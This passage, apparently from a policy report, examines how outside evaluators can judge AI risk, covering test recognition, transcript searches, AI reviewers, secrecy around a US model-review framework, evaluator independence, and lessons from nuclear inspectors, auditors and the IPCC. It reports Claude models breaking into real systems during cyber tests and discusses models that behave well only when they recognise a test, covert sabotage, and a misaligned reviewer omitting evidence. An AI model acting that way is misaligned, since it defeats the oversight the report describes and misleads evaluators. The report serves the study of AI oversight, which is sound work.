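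Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do to a real company. Suppose a tenth of the aligned models in the worked example failed the test for this reason. If the misaligned models didn't recognise the test, 60 of them would fail along with 90 aligned ones, so most failures would be false alarms. Cases like Claude's are still incidents because they affected real companies, but they are weaker evidence about what the model would do if it knew the systems were real.

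### What a search would have found

A search that finds nothing is evidence that nothing is there only to the extent that it would have found something if it were there. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

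Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. It is much better evidence than the first search, mostly because it covered many more transcripts.

Finding all four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search is accurate. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones. And a first scan for web addresses could easily miss a model that sabotaged an experiment without going online.

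Observers can check a search as they would a monitor, by planting realistic incidents for it to find. If they plant 59 incidents and the search finds them all, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of incidents like those. They would then have to argue that real incidents resemble the planted ones, which is much harder to show for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

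In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its grounds for judging what AI agents can do. This is reasonable for capabilities that people would want to show off. If a widely available model could run a whole field of research without help, some of its users would probably say so. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence about an internal model that few people can use. It is almost no evidence against covert sabotage, because a model that did it well would leave nothing to report. The bound that follows from a run of tests without a failure has the same weakness, since it covers only failures that the tests could have revealed.

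### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Anthropic's August report covered an internal model called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic deserves credit for including it. But Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the company's report, so for that review they knew Model 2 only from Anthropic's description. Anyone testing Anthropic's products in July would have missed its most capable model. Anyone testing OpenAI's products would likewise have missed the unreleased model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

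Observers can roughly estimate an unseen model's capabilities by extending the trend in the models they have seen. If a developer's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 14 points a year, the internal model should score about seven points higher. Observers can't estimate dispositions this way, because no comparable trend exists for them. Anthropic's report lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

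A finding about "Anthropic's models" is too broad unless the observer knows that it has seen all of them. It is safer to name the models and the date, and to state which models the observer tested and which it knows about only from the developer. Even a complete list goes out of date when the next training run produces a new checkpoint.

### When AI agents read the evidence

Charnock and colleagues describe the AI agents that did much of the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation as "often-unreliable". Observers will keep using them anyway, because no human team could read 9.2 million transcripts. The agents' mistakes can therefore end up in the observers' findings.

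Suppose an observer has 30,000 episodes, of which 30 are serious. An AI reader catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 27 serious episodes and about 300 harmless ones, so people read 327 episodes instead of 30,000 and miss only three serious ones. But if the AI reader catches only half of the serious episodes, it flags 15 of them along with the same 300 harmless ones. The flagged pile is almost the same size, and nothing in it shows that the AI reader missed 15 serious episodes.

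Checking a random sample of the unflagged episodes by hand wouldn't help much either, because a sample of 300 would contain none of the missing 15 about 86% of the time. Planted incidents are a better check, because they show directly how much the reader misses. The observer could also give the same material to a model from a different developer and have people examine the cases where the two disagree.

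Those two models may still share blind spots, particularly if they learned from similar data. The problem is worse when a developer's model judges evidence about itself or a closely related model. Claude reviewed the transcripts in Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude, and the August risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. If Claude has learned to see some behaviour as harmless, it may do it and fail to flag it. If Claude were misaligned, it might also have a reason to leave things out. There is no evidence that this happened, but Claude's review alone can't rule it out.

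Outsiders can check an AI reader's work only if they know how the observer used it. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, acknowledges that the team published a methodology appendix but not its prompts or code. Critics can therefore dispute the team's interpretation of the passages it quoted, but they can't rerun the analysis to check for omissions.

### Access and evidence

In September 2026, after several AI companies had promised access to outside evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to ensure that their results are useful. Arguments about desks and laptops for evaluators can obscure the distinction between access and evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. An assessor with full access to a monitoring system may see no alerts for a month, but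 if the monitor would also have stayed silent during an attack, the lack of alerts is not evidence of safety.

METR's experience at Anthropic bears this out. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were at all sure how to combine it.

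One reason is that companies' claims are often too vague to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking companies' safety arguments and more on ordinary science, forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them. For example, an assessor with the right access could test in a few days whether a monitor catches at least 90% of staged attempts to disable it, but would struggle to test the claim that "our monitoring is strong".

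Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is more pessimistic. He compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The sentencing software is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret, so a court could fix this by ordering disclosure. Rost argues that disclosure no longer works for models that detect tests and adjust their behaviour, even if the overseer has the weights and training logs. This is a hypothesis based on ratings he made alone, and he notes that weak oversight of the most capable systems may instead result from badly designed institutions.

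Weights and logs allow experiments that a transcript doesn't, though Rost is right that they don't solve the problem by themselves. In one experiment, described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. In the worked example, suppose that after one clean test an observer adds an examination of the model's internals that catches 30% of misaligned models, whether or not they recognise tests, and raises no false alarms. A clean result from it would lower the chance of misalignment from about 9% to about 6%. No number of ordinary tests could achieve that against models that recognise all of them. Showing that such an examination really catches 30% is hard, since researchers may not know which internal patterns to look for.

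Logs of real use help for a different reason. A model doing a customer's ordinary work has less cause to suspect a test, and governments care most about how it behaves in real use. If newer Claude models behaved well in AISI's tests but badly in comparable real work, test recognition would be the better explanation of their improvement. If they behaved equally well in both, the case that training caused the improvement would be stronger. However, real use rarely gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so even years of logs showing no misconduct may be weak evidence of what it would do if it had that chance.

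Tests at many checkpoints can show how a behaviour developed. Apollo Research lists test recognition among the limits of testing only the final checkpoint, and earlier checkpoints may recognise fewer tests. If misbehaviour disappeared during training just as the model began to mention tests, an observer should suspect that the model had learned to behave well when it recognises a test. If misbehaviour disappeared before then, it is more plausible that training removed it. A clean result from an early checkpoint does not rule out problems that later training introduced.

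Several independent observers are more useful than one if they make different mistakes. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and to let them say where their conclusions differ. Five evaluators who run similar tests would be no better off than the observer in the last row of the table if the model recognises every test. An evaluator who runs tests, one who studies the model's internals and one who reads logs would have a better chance of catching what the others miss.

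A weak test still has some value. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns that policymakers who ignore imperfect evaluations usually end up with no evidence. He wants readers to know exactly who the evaluators were, what they did, how they did it and what they found. A fall from 10% to 9% is still information, and it does little harm if nobody reports it as a pass.

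## Who controls the observer and what it may publish

A set of accurate reports can still mislead if someone other than the observer chooses which ones appear. Suppose a government institute tests 20 models in a year and finds serious problems in four, and its superiors hold back three of those four reports. The other 17 reports are published unaltered, and only one of them describes a serious problem. A reader would put the rate at about 6%, when the institute found 20%. Even a reader who suspected that reports were missing couldn't correct the figure without knowing how many models the institute had tested.

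An observer can therefore lose credibility without making a mistake, just because readers know that the people who pay it, command it or edit its reports could have changed what it published, even if they did not.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government's main scheme for seeing frontier models early comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how it works. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, leads development of a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model that does well enough on it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to "trusted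 partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The NSA's director makes the final decision on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public won't get to comment on the criteria, as it usually can when the federal government sets a standard.

The order says it doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, but companies may not feel free to refuse. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides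 its model poses a national-security risk.

The scheme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review period is too short.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it with more than ten companies at a closed meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from this preview and that a coalition from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published.

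Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its case. The first release ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost nothing in them except that two senior science and technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of another 30 records, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

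### What the secrecy protects

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records it withheld. One is the seven-page framework. Another 28, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners. The last is a draft executive order, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and that the draft order is privileged.

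Some arguments for secrecy are convincing. Developers could train on a published benchmark and ruin it as a test. A detailed report on what a new model can break into would help attackers before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where else to look for an unreleased model. Companies may also share more information with officials if they expect it to stay confidential, though the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such information in federal systems makes those systems a target.

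These are reasons to protect test questions, some results and the names of partners, but much weaker reasons to withhold all seven pages of a framework that the government has already discussed with more than ten companies. The government says it can't reasonably separate out any part for release. Outsiders can't check this, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on it as of 6 November.

The threshold is a harder case, because a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. In a truly voluntary scheme, though, that developer could stay out. If Ji is right that companies can't refuse, gaming the threshold is a real danger, but the government is also enforcing rules the public can't read.

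Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that more openness could prevent. Allen argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get early access. The documents released so far show no favouritism, but they contain so little information that this is weak evidence against it.

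The government could also publish how many models it tested, how many qualified, how long each review took, what requirements a trusted partner must meet and what legal authority it relies on, all without revealing any test questions. In the example of the 20 models, readers could have told from the number tested alone that three reports were missing.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

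The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch errors. The FrontierMath audit showed that such errors are likely even in careful work. If the classified benchmark had similar faults, a dangerous model might escape review, or a harmless model's release might be delayed by a month.

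The NSA also has its own uses for these models, since breaking into foreign networks is part of its work. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants early access to a model has a reason to designate it as covered. Even if the NSA doesn't let this influence its designations, other governments and foreign developers may not believe that.

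The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

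But the assessors depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which would choose them, is also the NSA's parent department. They would probably be good at finding a technical mistake in the benchmark, but less able to resist senior officials who wanted a particular answer. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent agency, to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The institute could do this without naming the partners.

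### Who commands CAISSI

CAISSI, which tests models for the Commerce Department and has a role in the new framework, lost two directors in 2026. In April its new director, Collin Burns, left within a week. According to Washington Post sources, officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict (cited in Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

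In June the administration reportedly told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former government officials who said CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

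Critics worry that the White House could have CAISSI's findings "altered or muted" to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

Both could turn out to be right, since a better-funded centre can run better tests and still have less freedom to report the results. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But outsiders couldn't detect an alteration while CAISSI publishes nothing, and an informal reporting line makes it harder to find out later who gave which instruction. A written rule that the White House may classify parts of a report but not change its conclusions would help, particularly if CAISSI's staff could tell Congress when someone broke it.

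### The terms Apollo Research accepted

Private evaluators don't answer to a president, but the developers they examine control their access and can influence what they publish. Apollo Research accepted several conditions on its two planned reports in return for access to OpenAI. The table compares those conditions, as quoted by Mowshowitz, with the minimum conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's September letter.

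| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Letter's minimum conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | For a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety |
| What staff say | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Candid one-to-one conversations, and publication subject only to the same limits on redaction |
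| Openness about limits | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions, and say when OpenAI refuses to attest | Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms |
| Access | Selected models, records and researchers | The same as the company's own highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data |

The rule on unfavourable findings is valuable because it stops OpenAI from cutting a conclusion merely because it is embarrassing. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind the conclusion, and readers then have to trust Apollo. The missing evidence may matter a lot, as it did when examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

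It is reasonable to be careful with what staff say, because an engineer may be wrong or out of date, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. Apollo can often check a remark against logs. But when no record exists, for example because a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, OpenAI effectively has a veto over the evidence.

Apollo's right to report a refusal weakens that veto. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to 100 statements, of which 80 are harmless and 20 are damaging. OpenAI refuses to attest to 8 of the harmless ones and 15 of the damaging ones. When Apollo reports a refusal, readers should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the statement was damaging from 20% to about 65%, which they couldn't do if Apollo had to keep refusals secret.

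OpenAI could defeat this by refusing to attest to anything, since a refusal would then carry no information about the statement. Apollo could partly counter that by publishing how many attestations it asked for and how many it got. If the count were 0 out of 100, readers would at least know they were missing everything the staff had said.

The letter's signatories also want evaluators to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues even if a company dislikes their findings, and direct contact with the company's board. They oppose any payment that depends on the result. The terms Mowshowitz quotes don't guarantee Apollo a second stay at OpenAI, so Apollo has a reason to be gentle with the company if it hopes to return.

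Evaluators have little power to insist on the letter's conditions. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted access at OpenAI that fell short of them. That was probably still the right decision, since partial access is better than none. As long as companies can choose among evaluators, one that insists on every condition may lose its place to a less demanding one.

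### Money and affiliations

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for close ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

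These two charges imply opposite biases. Someone who already believes AI is very dangerous might exaggerate a risk, while someone with friends or career hopes at a developer might play it down. The biases wouldn't reliably cancel out, but knowing their direction helps readers judge a finding. When METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, for example, the finding was hard to explain as alarmism. Being too close to Anthropic was a more plausible explanation, although METR's criticism of the company's evidence counts against it.

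METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That deals with the direct conflict in this case, but METR is now one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it needs a rule for future conflicts. It could publish its staff's financial interests in developers and close family ties to them, and keep anyone with either off the relevant assessment. The letter calls for evaluators to disclose and mitigate such conflicts, and METR could do so with little effort.

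A complete ban on past connections would do much more harm, because it would exclude everyone who had worked at a frontier developer, including many of the people who know where to look. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. Booz Allen, a large contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but each would have a reason to find fault with a rival. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its assessors, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. Turning down that much money is good evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but OpenAI could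 make another offer, so Goodfire should disclose any further talks.

### How statistical offices protect their figures

Governments have long published figures that embarrass them, and statisticians have developed rules for doing so. The UN General Assembly endorsed ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 2014. Under them, statistical agencies choose their methods on professional grounds, publish information about those methods, and may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. The laws and rules the agencies work under are public. Agencies must keep data about individual people and companies strictly confidential and use them only for statistics.

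Combining public rules with confidential data might resolve the dispute over Executive Order 14409. A statistical office can keep every company's answers confidential and still publish its questionnaire, method and totals. The NSA could likewise keep its questions secret and publish the rules and the totals.

The principles were severely tested in the United States on 1 August 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Such revisions are normal because many employers respond late, but these were unusually large. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term, but the law lets the president remove a commissioner early,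 and none of the ten UN principles explicitly forbids it.

Targeting the commissioner was a poor way to get different numbers, because career staff calculate them by a published method and the commissioner sees them only once they are final. The bureau published its next report on schedule, on 5 September. It showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's figure down again, to a loss of 13,000.

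The routine protected the figures for at least a month after the commissioner's dismissal, which the law had failed to prevent. But because of the dismissal, if a later commissioner reports strong job growth, some people will suspect that the president's displeasure influenced the figure, even if it is correct. The bureau has one defence that AI evaluators mostly lack. Once a year it checks its survey against a nearly complete count of jobs from unemployment-insurance tax records, so a false trend would be hard to keep up.

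| Safeguard | Labour statistics, August 2025 | US government tests of AI models, November 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Yes | No, the framework is secret | Apollo has published its main terms |
| Public method | Yes | No, the cyber benchmark is classified | Both reports are to describe it |
| Regular publication | Yes, and it continued | CAISSI has stopped publishing | Two reports planned |
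| Freedom from outside editing | Yes | Doubtful, given the reported order to stop publishing | Partial, because of redaction and attestation |
| Protection against removal | Weak | Weak | OpenAI need not invite Apollo back |

A fixed timetable seems the easiest of these safeguards to copy. CAISI could announce that it will publish something about every model it tests within, say, 60 days of release, even if security officials cut most of the details. A missing report would then be as obvious as a missing jobs report, and Congress could ask about that particular model instead of why reports in general had stopped.

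## How nuclear inspectors, auditors, election observers and scientific panels limit their claims

Evaluators of AI choose their own words for each report. METR told readers that the risk from Anthropic's July models was probably low, but gave its low opinion of Anthropic's evidence only later in the report. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors must choose from a few fixed phrases, and written rules tie each phrase to what they were able to see. Anyone who knows the rules can tell from a single word whether nuclear inspectors were able to rule out hidden uranium.

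### Nuclear inspectors

The IAEA checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare their nuclear material and the agency verifies it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the material Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

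IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the strongest conclusion the agency may reach about a country depends on the country's agreements. If a country has only the basic safeguards agreement, the agency can conclude at most that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If the country also has an additional protocol, and the agency has finished evaluating the country as a whole, it can replace "declared" with "all". Inspectors also look for signs of undeclared material in countries without the protocol, and would report any they found. But according to IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency can't give credible assurance that such a country has no undeclared material.

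The IAEA's counts for 2024 show how often each wording applies:

| Agreement in force | What the agency concluded had stayed in peaceful use | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agreement and protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material | 75 |
| Basic agreement and protocol, evaluation unfinished | Declared nuclear material | 61 |
| Basic agreement only | Declared nuclear material | 31 |
| Basic agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | No conclusion | 15 |
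| Agreements on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The items covered | 3 |
| Voluntary agreements of the five recognised nuclear powers | Material in selected facilities, unless properly withdrawn | 5 |

According to an EU statement to the agency's board, 75 countries received the "all" conclusion for 2025, and the evaluations of 63 were unfinished. Signing the protocol is therefore not enough to receive the stronger wording.

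The 15 countries without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material, but their exemption suspends the agency's right to check. The board recognised this weakness in 2005, but for almost two decades the agency kept drawing conclusions about such countries that went further than its access supported. It announced in its 2023 statement that it would stop.

A country can also lose the stronger wording through no fault of its own. According to the EU statement, Ukraine again did not get the "all" conclusion for 2025, because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. The agency could still draw the weaker conclusion.

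After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors visited only one declared site in the latest reporting period, the Bushehr power plant. Before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, and had verified all but eight kilograms. It could no longer give any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

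Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The agency reported the traffic and asked to inspect the tunnels, but it didn't claim that Iran was moving the uranium.

The IAEA's director general told the board in June that inspectors had also lost "continuity of knowledge" (IAEA, 2026). This is the unbroken record that lets inspectors vouch today for material they counted last year. They keep it with cameras and tamper-evident seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

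The inspectors kept to their wording under this pressure. The agency's board, made up of governments, decides how to respond to it. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Iran objected that the decision risked politicising a technical matter. This division of labour lets inspectors write "cannot verify" without having to decide on a punishment, but it has not restored their access to the bombed facilities.

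### Financial auditors

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to influence the people who rely on them. An unqualified opinion, often called a clean one, means that the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that they are. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish accounting supervisor's edition of an international standard, sets out when an auditor must give one of three other opinions:

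| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified: fair "except for" the errors | Adverse: not fair |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified: fair "except for the possible effects" of the gap | Disclaimer: no opinion |

Suppose a company reports a profit of €100 million and the auditor treats errors above €5 million as material. If the company has overvalued the stock in one warehouse by €8 million and refuses to correct it, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the company has invented half its sales, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If a flood destroyed the warehouse's records and the error could be as much as €8 million, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the records of most sales are missing, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion.

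If a company's managers restrict the audit after it has begun, the standard also requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, when the possible effects are pervasive, withdraws. An auditor who can't withdraw must disclaim an opinion. The report must give the reason under a heading that names the type of opinion. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers might take it for general approval.

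A full financial audit aims at reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. A review costs less and gives only limited assurance. The reviewer mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit together, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. How much confidence that report justifies depends on how thoroughly the reviewer looked. AI auditors have proposed assurance levels for the same reason.

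GAO, the US government's own auditor, has been unable to give an opinion on the government's main consolidated accounts for any financial year from 1997 to 2025, 29 years in a row. According to a GAO issue summary, one of the main reasons is serious financial management problems at the Defense Department. These refusals, called disclaimers, have not been enough to make the government fix the problems. A listed company would find even one disclaimer much harder to tolerate, because its lenders and shareholders rely on the auditor's opinion.

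Private auditors have more reason than public ones to avoid reporting that they lack evidence, because the companies they audit pay them. EY, one of the world's largest audit firms, gave the German payments company Wirecard clean opinions for years, including on its 2018 accounts. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed, and Wirecard collapsed within days. Auditing rules already covered what EY should write when it lacked evidence, but EY could apply them only if it recognised that the evidence was missing.

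### Election observers

International election observers agreed on common rules in the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, launched at the UN in October 2005. A full mission must examine the months before a vote, election day, and the handling of complaints afterwards. A smaller mission may examine one issue, such as voter registration, but it must state publicly that its work was limited and that it draws no conclusion about the election as a whole.

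The declaration requires the host country to guarantee observers access to every stage of the election, freedom of movement, and freedom to publish without interference. It also tells organisations not to send observers where their presence would probably make a clearly undemocratic election look legitimate.

The election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) can refuse to observe an election, as it did in Russia in 2021. It had planned to send 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers to the parliamentary election, but Russia, citing the pandemic, allowed it 50 in total. The office announced in August that it wouldn't observe the election. Its director said that observers must be able to decide for themselves how many people they need.

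That principle matters more than the number. If 25 pairs of observers each visited ten randomly chosen polling stations and found problems at half of the 250, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which might be small enough for some purposes. But a government that sets the size of the mission can also prevent it from covering distant regions or the months before the vote.

The office had already cancelled its observation of Russia's 2007 election because of a cap of 70 observers and visa delays. Parliamentarians from the OSCE and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, went anyway and reported that the election wasn't fair. The office followed its rule both times, but this left Russian voters and other governments without a detailed finding they could have used. Refusing to observe puts pressure on a host only if the host wants the observers' approval, and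 Russia evidently didn't need it.

### Accident investigators

Air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) states a "probable cause", and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use investigators' factual records as evidence in court.

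The board's weaker wording is that it couldn't determine the cause, or some part of it. In 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. The NTSB reported in 1992 that it couldn't find conclusive evidence of the cause. Findings from another 737 crash, near Pittsburgh in 1994, led the board to revise that report in 2001 and conclude that the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. If the board had guessed at a cause in 1992, it might have had more trouble changing its mind.

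After an EgyptAir flight crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, the US National Transportation Safety Board faced pressure from the Egyptian government over its investigation. Using flight recordings, the board concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash. The recordings couldn't settle why he made them, and the board reported that it hadn't determined the reason. Egypt's investigators rejected the board's conclusion and argued for a mechanical fault.

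Manufacturers and airlines help the NTSB collect facts, because they know the aircraft best, but they don't write the analysis. In 2024 the board found that Boeing had given journalists unreleased information about an investigation into a door panel that blew off a 737 in flight, and then cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's records. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI itself decided which records the investigators could see.

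### Scientific panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews other people's research, so its wording depends on the state of the evidence more than on access. Its authors use two scales, last revised in 2010. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. The likelihood scale expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Unless the authors say otherwise, a likelihood term also implies high or very high confidence.

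The fixed terms let readers follow how a conclusion changes. In 2001 the panel judged that greenhouse gases were likely to have caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it called this very likely, and in 2013 it judged that humans were extremely likely to have caused more than half of the warming since 1951. By 2021 it considered human influence on warming unequivocal.

The panel's terms for likelihood and confidence don't guarantee good evidence. Its 2007 assessment gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The claim had no sound scientific basis, and the panel withdrew it in 2010. An outside review that year also criticised authors for attaching high confidence to vague statements with little support. Experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers tend to interpret "very likely" as a lower probability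 than the panel intends, though printing the numbers next to the words helps.

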